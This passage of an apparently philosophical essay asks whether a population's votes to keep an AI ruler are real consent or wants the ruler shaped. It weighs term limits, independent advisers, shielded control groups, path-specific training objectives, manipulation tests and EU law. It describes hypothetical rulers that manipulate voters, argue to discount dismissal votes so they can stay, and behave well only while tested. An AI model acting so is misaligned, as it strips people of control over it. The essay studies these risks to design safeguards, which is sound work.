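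The fourth neighbour's indifference may likewise suit her well and still tell us little about whether people should be able to contest planning decisions. The man next door may be about to lose his house to a new road, and her indifference can't settle what he is owed. A critic can say this without accusing her of anything, but the critic does need some view about what people are owed, and she may not share it.

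### Prisoners and dupes

Others object that discounting is disrespectful and has a bad record. *Minds of Their Own* (Narayan, 2002) describes two imaginary figures that recur in discussions of women in other cultures. The "prisoner of patriarchy" has oppression forced on her entirely against her will, and the "dupe of patriarchy" goes along with it because she has been deceived. A sceptic could easily treat the 92% the same way, dismissing them all as either frightened or brainwashed without asking whether any of them had thought about their vote.

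The feminist philosopher Serene Khader argues in *What Should Feminists Want from a Conception of Autonomy?* that a theory on which oppression makes people less autonomous gives powerful people an excuse to ignore what the oppressed say. This is because people appeal to autonomy to limit paternalism, which means overriding someone for her own good. Her main example is girls in poor countries who leave school early to marry. Some programmes tried to raise the girls' ambitions, although the girls said they had few economic prospects. Others overlooked the violence at school that girls were escaping. A girl who accepts her parents' match may dream of a career and also see, correctly, that no decent jobs await girls who finish school. Stopping the marriage without offering her an alternative could ruin her.

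*Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, summarises three mistakes that Khader's book on the subject says outsiders make. A critic of the referendum could make all three.

- Outsiders mistake a choice among bad options for a settled preference. A voter who keeps the ruler to avoid a year of failing hospitals may not like AI rule at all.
- They overlook trade-offs that circumstances have forced on people. Khader's example is a woman who risks HIV infection because refusing her husband could cost her his income and her physical safety. A voter might similarly give up her say in government to keep her daughter's kidney treatment, while valuing both.
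- They mistake an unfamiliar way of living well for deprivation. Older voters might pity young people who never go to a political meeting, when the young people spend those evenings on music and friends and are doing fine.

Elizabeth Barnes has made a related complaint on behalf of disabled people. She argues that physical disability doesn't by itself make a life worse, relying partly on disabled people who say they value their lives as they are. Critics often attribute such statements to adaptation. In her *Precis of The Minority Body*, Barnes calls this a testimonial injustice, which means believing people less because they belong to a stigmatised group. A review of the full book in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* gives two further replies. Men can't become pregnant, but nobody thinks a man's contentment with this is an adaptation to his lack of options. And a critic who calls disabled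 people's contentment adaptive has assumed that their situation is bad, which is the point in dispute.

If these objections are right, the 8% who voted against the ruler could not justify seizing the power stations and expelling it in the name of what everyone else "really" wanted. They would be acting like the development programmes that Khader criticises, but with more force. We can still ask whether the vote is good evidence. The reviewer of Khader's book also finds a gap in her argument. She shows that calling people non-autonomous has harmful results, but the claim could still be true.

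Another difference is that in Khader's and Barnes's cases, the people doing the discounting are usually stronger than the people they discount. In the country with the AI ruler, the ruler holds the power, and a critic who doubts the 92% can't force anyone to do anything. Barnes's defence also applies less well here. She trusts preferences that come from who a person is, such as her sex or her disability, and is suspicious of those that come from injustice or social distortion. It is unsettled whether the ruler's influence is a distortion, so we can't use her principle to decide whether to trust the preferences of the 92%.

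Disabled people's testimony also offers a real example of Elster's weaker sign of autonomy, that a person still wants things she can't get. *What are Adaptive Preferences?* points out that many deaf people don't regret being unable to hear music. They do object to bad schooling, exclusion and the refusal to treat sign language as equal to speech. If the 92% also complained freely about taxes, exams and waiting times, their support for the ruler would be more believable than if they were pleased with everything. The sign is imperfect, since a ruler that changed only people's wish to dismiss it would leave their other complaints intact.

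Khader's remedy is to talk to the people concerned. Outsiders start with a vague idea of a decent life, then work out the details with those people. She admits that people who still prefer something harmful after the conversation remain a hard case.

### Every want has a cause

A defender of the ruler may also say that discounting shaped wants would leave nobody with any wants to count. Parents teach children what to eat and whom to admire, and schools teach them which history is theirs. Christman (1991), in *Autonomy and Personal History*, begins from the fact that no person is "self-made". Khader notices that critics worry about a girl who has learned that women shouldn't earn money, but rarely about a boy who has learned that he must earn it because he is a boy, although both absorbed what was around them.

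An AI ruler has a better version of this defence than any parent. Suppose it can build a railway, a motorway or neither. It predicts that the railway will make people fonder of city life, the motorway will make them fonder of gardens, and building neither will make them more attached to their villages. Any choice will change what people want, and the ruler knows this in advance. Since it can't avoid influencing their wants, it seems unfair to blame it for doing so.

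The objection is right that a want shouldn't be discounted just because something shaped it. Everyone's wants are shaped, so the same discount would apply to every voter, and halving every vote's weight would leave the result at 92%. A critic has to explain why only some kinds of shaping justify a discount.

Someone deciding whether to discount people's acceptance can start with the ruler's reasons. Building a railway because people need to travel, while foreseeing that they will come to love cities, is different from building it because city dwellers vote to keep the ruler. One decision can't reveal the motive, but a pattern of decisions may. Suppose that on 20 occasions the ruler chose between two policies that served people equally well, and that one of each pair would raise its support. A ruler that ignored its own support should pick that policy about half the time, and the chance of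 it doing so at least 19 times would be about one in 50,000. It is hard to find somebody who can tell that two policies would serve people equally well, because a ruler can usually give a respectable reason for the one that helps it.

It also matters whether people have other influences. A child whose parents tell her one thing may hear another from her teacher and a third from her friends, and she can use each to question the others, even if none of them is neutral. She would lose that protection if the same system wrote her lessons, advised her parents and supplied her friends.

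People also approve of some ways of shaping what others want because the results are good. Nussbaum discusses educational videos made by an Indian association of self-employed women, which encouraged women to see that they had more options. She observes that nobody would call the videos progress if they had taught women to hide indoors all day. An AI ruler could likewise defend its influence by saying that it has made people calmer and less quarrelsome, and that these changes are improvements. It might be right, but it would be the judge of its own influence, so this defence needs a standard that comes from somebody else.

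### When the ruler makes the charge

If critics may discount votes to keep the ruler, the ruler may ask to discount votes to dismiss it. It could defend this with largely true claims, since people do cling to what they know and many distrust machines for poor reasons. Some of the 8% may miss the old government mainly because they were young under it.

Suppose 55% of voters choose to dismiss an AI ruler and 45% choose to keep it. The ruler accepts the count but offers evidence that a fifth of those who voted for dismissal acted from prejudice or habit. If their votes don't count, dismissal loses 44 to 45 and the ruler stays. The ruler's finding about each of those voters might even be accurate.

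Barnes's reviewers raise the same difficulty in a milder case, disability. They agree that nobody may assume that contented disabled people have adapted to something bad. But they suggest that nobody may assume that these people haven't adapted either, since that takes for granted that their situation isn't bad. If so, their testimony might be useless to both sides. By the same reasoning, neither the referendum votes of the 92% nor those of the 8% would be evidence about the ruler.

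The most likely solution is to count everyone's ballot once, whatever caused it, and let doubts about causes affect only how confident people should be that the result reflects the quality of rule. A ruler that lost by 55 to 45 would have to go, though it could still argue afterwards that prejudice caused its loss. If a ruler won by 92 to 8, it would stay but remain subject to inspection. This approach treats the two sides alike, but a country would occasionally dismiss a good ruler for silly reasons.

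The ruler might also argue that people would come to be grateful if they kept it, but this promise is almost no evidence of whether it is a good ruler or one skilled at changing wants. Suppose that 60% want it gone after its second year, and it predicts that they will like it by the tenth. Many reforms have become popular over time, but either kind of ruler could make this prediction, and either would probably be right.

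If votes for and against an AI ruler are both uninformative, someone still has to decide what happens by default. It seems fair to put the burden of proof on whoever claims the power. A surgeon who can't tell whether a patient's consent is genuine normally waits, rather than reasoning that a refusal would be equally doubtful and going ahead. Emergencies are an exception, and a ruler could claim that exception if its departure would close the hospitals. The principle would also count against most human governments, since they have influenced their voters too.

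### Five tests for the 92%

Philosophers have proposed several tests for deciding which wants deserve full weight. A test produces a false pass when it gives full weight to a want that should count for less because of how the ruler shaped it. The important question for each test is whether a ruler far more capable than its subjects could cause false passes.

| Question about the voter's want | Could the ruler cause a false pass? | Who would judge? | What does it cost? |
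|---|---|---|---|
| Would it survive if she learned its cause? | Yes, by giving her a false cause or making her comfortable with the real one | The voter, once somebody else has found the real cause | Little to ask, a great deal to investigate |
| Would it stay the same if other options opened? | Yes, if the change is lasting, or if the alternative is unfairly bad | Voters who have lived with both | Possibly years of worse government |
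| Would she endorse it on reflection? | Yes, by changing the standards she reflects with | The voter | Some of her time |
| Does she accept the history of how she came by it? | Yes, though it takes patience | The voter, with records to help her | Detailed records of her life |
| Does its content meet a minimum standard? | Not by changing her alone, but perhaps by influencing whoever sets the standard | Whoever sets and applies the standard | Setting aside some people's sincere wishes |

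Colburn's test is whether a person would keep a want after learning what caused it. Christman points out a problem in a note on a similar proposal by the philosopher Robert Young. Conditioning might be so strong that it also controls how a person feels when she learns where her want came from. A ruler could teach the fourth neighbour that everybody's opinions come from somewhere and that its own influence was well meant. She would then hear about the campaign that changed her, not mind, and pass the test. The test also requires someone to find out what the campaign was, and perhaps only the ruler would know.

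Elster's reversal test, which would bring human government back for a time, is the only test in which people learn something new about the alternative. But the humans who took over would be out of practice after the ruler's long tenure, so queues would lengthen and voters would return to the ruler with relief. The ruler would pass the test without influencing anybody, because the comparison would be unfair to human government.

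Bruckner relies on reflection, which is practical to try with a few hundred randomly chosen voters, but it is hard to say how much reflection is needed. Bruckner accepts that some reflection is too shallow to count, since people can endorse muddled views, and that full information about every alternative is too much to ask. Between those extremes, a voter consults her own values. If the ruler has changed those values, further reflection will only make her surer of what she wants.

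Christman's test is the most careful of those that depend on the voter's own judgement. He looks at how a desire developed and requires three things, which Mele (1993), in *History and Personal Autonomy*, quotes in full. In plainer words, they are:

1. The person didn't resist the development of the desire when she paid attention to it, or wouldn't have resisted if she had paid attention.
2. Her lack of resistance didn't come from anything that inhibits self-reflection.
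3. Her reflection was at least minimally rational and involved no self-deception.

Asking how a desire developed catches some cases that simple reflection on the desire misses. A voter who is happy with what she wants now might still be appalled to learn that her school had quietly dropped every book critical of the ruler. The test doesn't rule out ordinary upbringing, since most people who consider how they came to like their parents' cooking find nothing to resist. Mele notes that Christman's rationality condition covers only a person's reflection on how the desire developed, so she could technically pass while being irrational now. He adds that Christman has told him he would like to require present rationality as well.

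A patient ruler could still get a voter past this test by changing her views in stages. It might first persuade her that officials are often tiresome, which is true, then a few years later that appeals rarely change anything, and later still that a person with a full life needn't bother with them. She doesn't resist any of these changes because each stage prepares her for the next. Her younger self would have resisted if somebody had shown her the whole sequence, so it matters whether the test applies to each step or to the sequence as a whole. Christman warns, against a rival theory on which a person is autonomous if her desires fit together well, that an entire life can be "'coherently' manipulated". He tries to avoid that result by considering how a person's desires developed, but his theory still relies on her judgement at each point in that history.

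Christman also accepts that a person might autonomously want other people to form her choices. Suppose a man is tired of being angry about politics and asks the ruler to cure him, and it does. He knows how he lost his anger, approves of it and would do it again. He is probably autonomous, and it would be insulting to treat him as a victim. But his later vote is not evidence of whether his old anger was justified, so a vote may be worthless as evidence even when the voter is autonomous.

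A person can't remember how thirty years of lessons, news and conversations changed her, so tracing where her wants came from would require someone to log them. That log would be very useful to anyone trying to influence her.

A minimum standard for content, such as Nussbaum's list of capabilities, doesn't depend on voters' state of mind, so the ruler can't meet it by changing what they want. But *What are Adaptive Preferences?* finds Nussbaum's method circular, because people with reliable preferences are supposed to help settle the list, and their preferences count as reliable only if they value what is on it. The paper proposes requiring instead that people have had an opportunity, whether or not they value it. If a monk who could have been rich rejects wealth, his view counts as evidence of what people need. The same view counts for less if it comes from a woman who has never had the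 chance to earn money.

Applied strictly to the referendum, this rule might exclude everyone who had never lived under human government. If four-fifths of the older voters backed the ruler, as in the earlier example, support would drop from 92% to 80%. Applied the same way thirty years earlier, the rule would have excluded the ruler's opponents, since none of them had ever lived under AI rule. It avoids this because it covers only opportunities that people widely regard as essential to a decent life, which include taking part in politics but not being governed by an AI system. That distinction is defensible, but it means that voters who could have taken part in politics under the ruler, for instance by contesting its decisions, would keep their full weight.

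*What are Adaptive Preferences?* also lets the standard vary with what people can reasonably expect at the time, so a level of health that was acceptable in the 16th century may be unjust in the 20th. This is sensible for medicine, but in government it could benefit a ruler who can shape those expectations. If everybody comes to regard arguing with an official as an outdated custom, it may drop off the list without anyone deciding to remove it.

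Khader's definition of an adaptive preference has a similar gap. She counts a preference as adaptive if it is inconsistent with basic flourishing, if it formed in conditions that don't favour flourishing, and if people might be persuaded to change it after scrutinising it and experiencing better conditions. Because of the last criterion, outsiders can't simply declare people mistaken and must expect to be able to persuade them. But if a ruler made a want impossible to change, then on a literal reading it would no longer be adaptive, even though it would be more worrying.

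Using all five tests together helps less than it seems to, because three of them depend on the voter's own judgement, and a ruler that had changed that judgement could cause false passes on all three. A failed test is stronger evidence than a passed one. If many of the 92% withdrew their support on learning how they had come by it, they would have done so even though the ruler had every opportunity to prevent it. The tests therefore seem better at detecting the ruler's influence than at ruling it out. The reversal test and a fixed minimum standard would give better evidence that a want deserved full weight, but they are also the most expensive and the most open to dispute.

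### What people would want if they knew more

All these tests start from wants that people actually have. Another approach is to work out what they would want under better conditions. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed this as a goal for the first superintelligent system. He illustrates the idea with a man who wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. The man asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. He wants box A in one sense, but he also wants box B in the sense that he would ask for it if he knew where the diamond was.

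Yudkowsky extends this to humanity as a whole. The system would estimate what people would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had grown up further together. It would act where those wishes agreed and hold back where they conflicted. Yudkowsky wanted to stop programmers from imposing their own values on everyone, and to avoid making one generation's moral errors permanent. For example, a system built in ancient Athens to serve its citizens' stated wishes would have protected slavery.

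The proposal seems to correct for adaptation. The second neighbour's vote would be based on the true figures about foreign hospitals instead of the ruler's, and the fourth neighbour's on what she would want after experiencing other ways of being governed. But someone has to work out what each person would want, and the ruler may be the only party able to do it.

1. People want to know whether they should keep the ruler.
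2. The ruler calculates that they would want to keep it if they knew more.
3. They can't check the calculation, so they accept it because they trust the ruler.
4. Whether they should trust the ruler is what they wanted to know.

Williams described the same circularity in people who believe their society is just because its own instructors told them so. Extrapolating what people would want makes the circularity harder to escape, because the ruler can overrule an actual vote by appealing to a hypothetical one. If 55% vote to dismiss the ruler, it can reply that they would have voted differently had they thought faster, and no vote could refute that.

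Even an honest ruler would have trouble deciding which facts people should learn, in what order, and what sort of person each of them wishes to be. It would also have to start either from people's present wants, which it has influenced, or from their old ones, which would mean guessing how those wants would have developed without its influence.

Yudkowsky used "distance" for how hard it would be to explain an extrapolated wish to the person as she is now. When the distance is short, a claim about what people would want can be tested by experiment. Suppose the ruler says that 70% of those who voted against it would change their minds after a week with the hospital records. An independent body could pick 500 of them at random, give them records that the ruler hadn't compiled, and ask them a week later. If only 20% changed their minds, the ruler's other extrapolations would deserve much less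 trust. A result near 70% would be weaker evidence if the ruler could talk to those people during the week, since it might cause the change it had predicted. Nobody can run the experiment when the distance is long, as it is for what humanity would want after growing up further together.

Several systems from rival developers could do the calculation separately. Agreement between them would be some evidence that the result was right, unless they had all learned from much the same data or from the ruler. People could also have the calculation done before handing over power, while their wants were still free of the ruler's influence. But they would then be living by an old forecast of their own wishes and would need some way to revise it.

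Christman gives a reason for doubt that would remain even if the calculation were perfect. He rejects the suggestion that a desire is autonomous if there are objectively good reasons for the person to identify with it, whatever she herself knows or wants. He argues that this cuts autonomy off from the decisions real people make, and so loses the idea of governing oneself. Extrapolated wishes come closer to the person, since they start from her actual wishes, but they still aren't her decision. If a patient refuses an operation that she would have accepted with a medical degree, her surgeon may keep explaining it to her, but he can't operate on the basis of the consent she would have given.

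## Which arrangements could keep the power to dismiss meaningful?

A country will struggle to find out whether its ruler has changed the voters if it waits until the referendum to ask. It could do better by making arrangements before it hands over power, while the ruler has not yet influenced what people want. Each arrangement would have a drawback if the ruler turned out to be good.

### Authority that runs out

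Under most consent-based checks, the ruler stays until people remove it. A country could instead have the ruler's authority lapse on a set date unless people renew it. Suppose a proposal passes only if more than half of all registered voters support it, and 30% want the ruler gone, 25% want to keep it and 45% don't vote. A proposal to dismiss the ruler and a proposal to renew its authority would both fail, so the ruler would stay under the first system and lose power under the second.

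Requiring a ruler to win renewal mainly ensures that people actively authorise it. A ruler can stay in power by default if people only have the power to dismiss it, but it can't win renewal unless many people act to keep it. Renewal does little about shaped preferences, because people who have come to love the ruler will happily turn out for it. Voters may also renew because they fear that hospitals will close without the ruler, so another government has to be ready to take over the day the ruler loses. The country may lose a good ruler because satisfied voters didn't bother to vote.

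A stricter rule would end the ruler's time in office after a fixed number of terms, however well it had done. The earlier model of a thousand referendums shows what this would change. Good rulers won 90% of votes and bad ones 30%, or 86% if they could reverse four-fifths of their defeats. If a vote takes place every five years and each result is independent of the others, rulers stay in office for these periods on average:

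| Ruler | Renewable without limit | At most two terms |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 50 years | 9.5 years |
| Bad, cannot shape votes | 7 years | 6.5 years |
| Bad, can shape votes | 36 years | 9.3 years |

The limit prevents about 26 years of bad rule if the ruler can shape votes, but it also prevents about 40 years of good rule if the ruler is good. The 26-year figure is probably too low, because a ruler that had permanently changed people's wants would win every vote, and only the limit would ever remove it.

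A term limit doesn't depend on acceptance, so it still works when everyone's wants have changed. But it weakens discipline, because a ruler in its last term can't earn another by governing well. For the same reason, that ruler has no motive to lower people's standards. Both motives would remain if the ruler cared who came next, and the next ruler might be a slightly altered copy of the present one. The law would therefore have to define what counts as a different ruler.

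Time without the ruler would also improve people's information. Some voters would then know both kinds of government, as Elster recommended, and the country would still have people who had run a ministry. To avoid a sudden changeover, ten ministries could take turns being run by human officials for a year each. The ruler would always run the other nine, and people would see how the tenth did without it. If the ruler is good, about a tenth of government would be worse than it could be. That seems a fairly modest loss, although one year may be too short for the officials to become competent.

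But voters can repeal a term limit. In December 2007 Venezuelans narrowly rejected constitutional changes that would have let President Hugo Chávez keep running for office. In February 2009 about 55% of voters chose to abolish term limits. If a referendum that keeps an AI ruler in office can also lift its term limit, the limit protects people only as long as they want it.

### Standards written in advance

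Before an AI takes power, people could write down the standards it must meet to stay. These might cover infant deaths, tap water quality, the wait for a human official to hear an appeal, and the number of people able to run a ministry without the AI. An independent body would measure the results, and the AI would have to leave if it missed too many targets, whatever voters thought of it by then.

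Standards outside the ruler's control protect discipline, because the ruler can't lower the cutoff in Ferejohn's model and has to perform well enough to meet it. If the measuring body publishes its figures, people also learn how well the ruler is performing. The standards don't authorise the ruler, because meeting a target doesn't give anyone a right to rule.

The ruler might deliver the listed results and neglect everything else. It might also influence the people who take the measurements, and Rost warns that a far more capable system could probably do this. Influencing them would be easier if they were judging fairness than if they were counting dead children. A good ruler could also lose office through bad luck, because an epidemic can raise infant deaths under any government. A country that dismissed its ruler for missing a single target would soon lose a good one. If there were ten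 targets and a good ruler had a 5% chance of missing each one in a given year for reasons beyond its control, it would miss at least one in 40% of years, but three or more in only about 1%.

Another objection is that the standards would bind people who never agreed to them. Thomas Jefferson made this argument about all laws in a letter to James Madison in 1789. He calculated from mortality tables that half of all living adults would be dead in about 19 years, and concluded that every constitution and law should expire after that period. Madison replied that later generations also benefit from what earlier ones did, and that expiring laws would leave people unsure of their rights. Elster's idea of precommitment doesn't resolve the objection, because the people setting these standards would be restricting their grandchildren's options as well as their own.

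Jefferson's objection is strong if the standards tell later generations how to live. Suppose that after thirty years, 80% of people want to move the money for human appeal officials to clinics. They may have good reasons, but the old standard would stop them. The objection is weaker if the standards only keep later generations able to choose, such as by requiring independent courts and a supply of trained administrators. People who inherit these safeguards can still decide to keep the ruler.

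A country could also make the standards easy to tighten and hard to loosen. Raising a target might take one vote, while lowering it might take two votes 15 years apart. A ruler that had shaped people's wants would have to sustain those wants for 15 years to get a target lowered. East Germans' attitudes lasted longer than that, so the delay would hinder a capable ruler without necessarily stopping it. People who had changed their minds for good reasons would have to wait just as long.

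### Figures and advice from elsewhere

The second neighbour, who voted to keep the ruler because of false figures about foreign hospitals, needs figures from another source. A country could pay for statisticians, auditors and newspapers that the ruler doesn't appoint, fund or supply with data. They would protect the value of acceptance as information. They would also help acceptance to authorise the ruler, because people who can get a second opinion are in a better position to consent.

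The experiment with the Beijing students suggests that access alone would probably achieve little. Putting the auditors' findings where people will see them, such as on the ballot paper, might work better. The country could also limit how much the ruler sends to voters before a referendum, since a similar limit removed the AI systems' lead over coached debaters in the British persuasion trials.

Human critics might still be unable to answer a far more capable ruler, so people could have their own AI advisers, built and run by other organisations. An adviser could check the ruler's claims as fast as the ruler made them, and warn its user when a message seemed designed to play on her fears. Advisers could also compare what the ruler told different households. The three voters whom a ruler could mislead with private reports were vulnerable only because they didn't compare the reports.

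But advisers could fail together if they had learned from the same data, or if the ruler controlled the computers they ran on. Each adviser's owner might also want to shape people's wants for its own ends. A woman who took all her opinions from one adviser would be no more independent than one who took them all from the ruler, so people would need several advisers with different owners. Even honest advice would do less for the fourth neighbour, since an adviser could only remind her of what she used to want and argue for it.

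A good ruler would face hostile advisers as well as honest ones. In the trials, inaccurate claims were associated with about as much persuasion as accurate ones, so voters might sometimes dismiss a good ruler because of a lie.

### Five hundred people the ruler cannot reach

Medical researchers find out what a drug does by comparing people who take it with people who don't. A country could do something similar by choosing a group at random and shielding it from the ruler's lessons, news and assistants. Suppose that 500 shielded people vote 55% to keep the ruler, while 500 randomly chosen exposed people vote 92%. The gap is 37 percentage points. Its standard error, which measures how far chance typically moves such a gap, is

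√(0.55 × 0.45 / 500 + 0.92 × 0.08 / 500) ≈ 0.025,

or about 2.5 points. The true gap therefore very probably lies between 32 and 42 points, and chance can't explain it.

Exposure to the ruler has raised support, but the gap between exposed and shielded people doesn't show how. The exposed people have heard the ruler's messages for thirty years, and they have also used its courts and water supply. If the shielded people live in a district that human officials govern, they know the ruler only by reputation, and some may vote against it because they have never seen how well it governs. The whole gap could come from either manipulation or gratitude that the ruler has earned.

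A third group could partly separate these explanations. Its members would use the ruler's courts and hospitals but have human teachers, independent news and no contact with the ruler's assistants. If 80% of them voted to keep the ruler, the services would seem to account for 25 points of the gap and the messages for 12. But services also change what people want. The woman who lost her taste for planning meetings after the ruler took over planning could have done so without receiving any messages from it. In this comparison, her adaptation would look the same as satisfaction with good service.

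Human teachers and journalists have shaped the shielded group, so its vote isn't a neutral measure of what people really want either. In this example, most people in both groups want to keep the ruler, so the gap gives no reason to dismiss it. The gap would matter more if only 45% of the shielded group wanted to keep the ruler. Even then, the country shouldn't replace everyone's votes with those of 500 people, but it could hold an inspection or an early second referendum.

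Such a group protects only the informing job, and it would be hard to maintain. The ruler would know who its members were and could treat their district unusually well, or unusually badly so that they looked ungrateful. Their relatives would tell them what the ruler had said. Adults who joined after 25 years of AI rule would show only which of its effects wear off. The cleanest comparison would therefore need children who grew up in the group, and they couldn't consent. If the ruler is good, those children would miss the better schools and hospitals that everyone else had, which would be a serious loss for them even if it were trivial for a large country.

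### A system with nothing to gain

All of these arrangements leave the ruler with a reason to change people's wants. Its designers could try to remove that reason, and Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) describe a way to do so in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*. They call part of a system's surroundings "delicate" if designers can't easily specify what it should be like and the system could easily cause harm by changing it on purpose. A person's political beliefs might be one example. They train the system so that it gets no credit for results it achieves by changing those beliefs, which avoids having to decide which beliefs to reward.

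Write R(a, Z) for the reward that a system gets for action a from people with wants Z. Let Zₐ be the wants that people would have after action a, and let Z₀ be the wants they would have if the system had taken some default action instead. Ordinary training favours the action with the highest

R(a, Zₐ).

A path-specific objective favours the action with the highest

R(a, Z₀).

The system still gains by building a better road, because people with the default wants would like it, but it gains nothing by making people easier to please.

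The earlier example of Bob and the conspiracy theories shows the difference. Over n steps, the ordinary system earned 100(n − 2) by making Bob like conspiracy theories. If the default is to leave him alone, a path-specific objective scores every step by what he would have wanted under that default. Showing him conspiracy theories throughout then earns −100n, so the system does better to leave him alone.

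The method doesn't stop a system from using changes it didn't set out to cause. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of an agent trying to reach an ice cream before it melts, with a person blocking the short path beside a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the water. The path-specific agent takes the long way round, but if the person falls in by accident, it takes the short path. Similarly, an AI ruler with this kind of objective wouldn't try to make people stop caring about appeals, but if they stopped caring because they had adapted, it might well close the appeals office.

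Farquhar and colleagues also tested the method on a simulated recommendation system whose users grew more interested in whatever they saw. The recommendations were about as accurate as under ordinary training and changed users' tastes more slowly, but even random recommendations changed them a little. The researchers conclude that removing the incentive makes a system safe only if accidental influence is unlikely to do harm. They call this condition stability and admit that it is hard to prove. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable because people hear from many sides. This would be much less true where one ruler ran the schools and the news.

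A designer could instead penalise a system for changing people's preferences. In one simulation in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), a recommender trained without a penalty scored 7.49 by the preferences users had at the time, but −0.08 by the preferences they had started with. The penalty lowered the first score to 5.28 and raised the second to 6.21. But if two rulers behaved like these systems and each population voted by its current preferences, the ruler that had changed its people's preferences would be more popular.

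These methods would keep acceptance informative, since a vote is better evidence of how people are governed if the ruler hasn't tried to influence it. But they would limit a good ruler, which would get no credit for helping people acquire better wants, as a piano teacher does. Designers would also face the difficulty, noted earlier, of defining a neutral default for a government. Both studies used small simulations, so they are weak evidence about a system that governs a country.

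More recent work tests whether finished models manipulate people. Google DeepMind (2026) describes a procedure in which researchers record people's attitudes, then randomly assign them to an AI model, with explicit or non-explicit steering, or to a comparison without AI. Afterward, the researchers measure participants' attitudes again and observe what they do. They track how well a model manipulates people and how readily it tries. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), who report these tests in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, call existing methods limited and have published their materials for others to use.

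Tests like these could show whether training had removed an AI ruler's reason to change what people want, if outsiders ran them before the system took power. The tests can't remove that reason themselves, and they would work less well on a system that could tell when it was being tested and behaved better until the test was over.

### What European law forbids

The European Union's AI Act already bans some manipulation by AI systems. The *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* set out four conditions that must all hold for the ban to apply.

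1. Somebody puts an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. The aim or the effect is to distort people's behaviour substantially, by impairing their ability to make an informed decision, so that they decide something they otherwise wouldn't have.
4. This causes significant harm to somebody, or is reasonably likely to.

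Parts of the ban fit the case of an AI ruler well. It covers manipulation that nobody intended, including techniques a system learned because people's feedback rewarded them. The Commission's examples include a system that notices it is being evaluated and hides its bad behaviour until the evaluation ends. For subliminal techniques, the Commission's guidelines cover influence on how people form values and opinions as well as on what they decide. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* describes this criterion as highly subjective and likely to be difficult to apply.

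The harm condition would be the main obstacle. The Commission mostly means physical, psychological, financial and economic harm, although broader harm to society can add to these. If an AI companion slowly made the fourth neighbour fonder of the ruler, she would be healthy, solvent and content, so the harm would be hard to name. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that using personal profiles to target voters could affect citizens significantly without causing significant harm in this sense. The Commission also excludes lawful persuasion and wants authorities to read the bans narrowly, because breaking them carries the Act's highest fines. DLA Piper (2025), a law firm, notes that the Act's general exceptions, such as the one for national security, apply to the bans too. A ruler with final power could describe much of its work as national security.

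Enforcement would also be difficult, because national authorities enforce much of the law and an AI ruler might control them. Companies face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, but each member state decides how far its own public authorities can be fined. The Commission's AI Office, which is outside any one national government, supervises systems whose developer also built the underlying general-purpose model. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, the office sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August 2026, some about the safety and security of models and others about copyright and training data.

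The EU's AI Act was still changing in late 2026. According to William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026), an amending law called the Digital Omnibus banned, from 2 December, AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. It also postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. The European Commission's guidelines on manipulation aren't binding. According to its announcement, *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025), the final interpretation belongs to the EU's Court of Justice.

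A ban on manipulative techniques mainly protects authorisation, because it treats obtaining a decision by manipulation as a wrong done to the person who made it. It would restrict a good ruler little, since such a ruler can explain itself openly. It would do little about adaptation, which can happen without manipulation.

### Developers' own thresholds

Developers could also refuse to release a system that was too good at changing minds. Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its safety rules in September 2025 (Google DeepMind, 2025) and kept it in the April 2026 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (Google DeepMind, 2026). A model reaches the threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes settings, in a way likely to add to harm on a severe scale. Google DeepMind must then produce a safety case, a reasoned argument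 that the remaining risk is acceptable, before releasing the model outside the company. It calls the threshold exploratory and expects that it may change substantially.

The threshold is aimed at people who misuse a model, for example to run a mass deception campaign. A ruler that manipulated its subjects for its own reasons would fit better under Google DeepMind's separate rules on models that might undermine human control. The company also recommends only moderate security for manipulative models, partly because the harm would build up slowly and society could defend itself. Both reasons are weaker for an AI ruler, which would have decades to work on people and might run the schools and news they would need to defend themselves. The company may also consider what rivals' models can already do when it weighs the risk, so the safeguards could weaken as manipulative models became common. *Google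 DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the update, finds that the framework still depends on the company's own judgement, with limited accountability to outsiders.

A country could set its own threshold for how well an AI system can change people's minds, have independent testers apply it, and refuse to give final power to any system that reached it. But the case for an AI ruler is that it would understand the world, including people, much better than they do, and current systems already out-argue champion debaters. Any system good enough for the job could probably change people's minds on a large scale, so a strict limit on that ability would exclude good rulers along with bad ones. The country could instead limit how readily a system used the ability, but people would then have to know what the system would do once in power.
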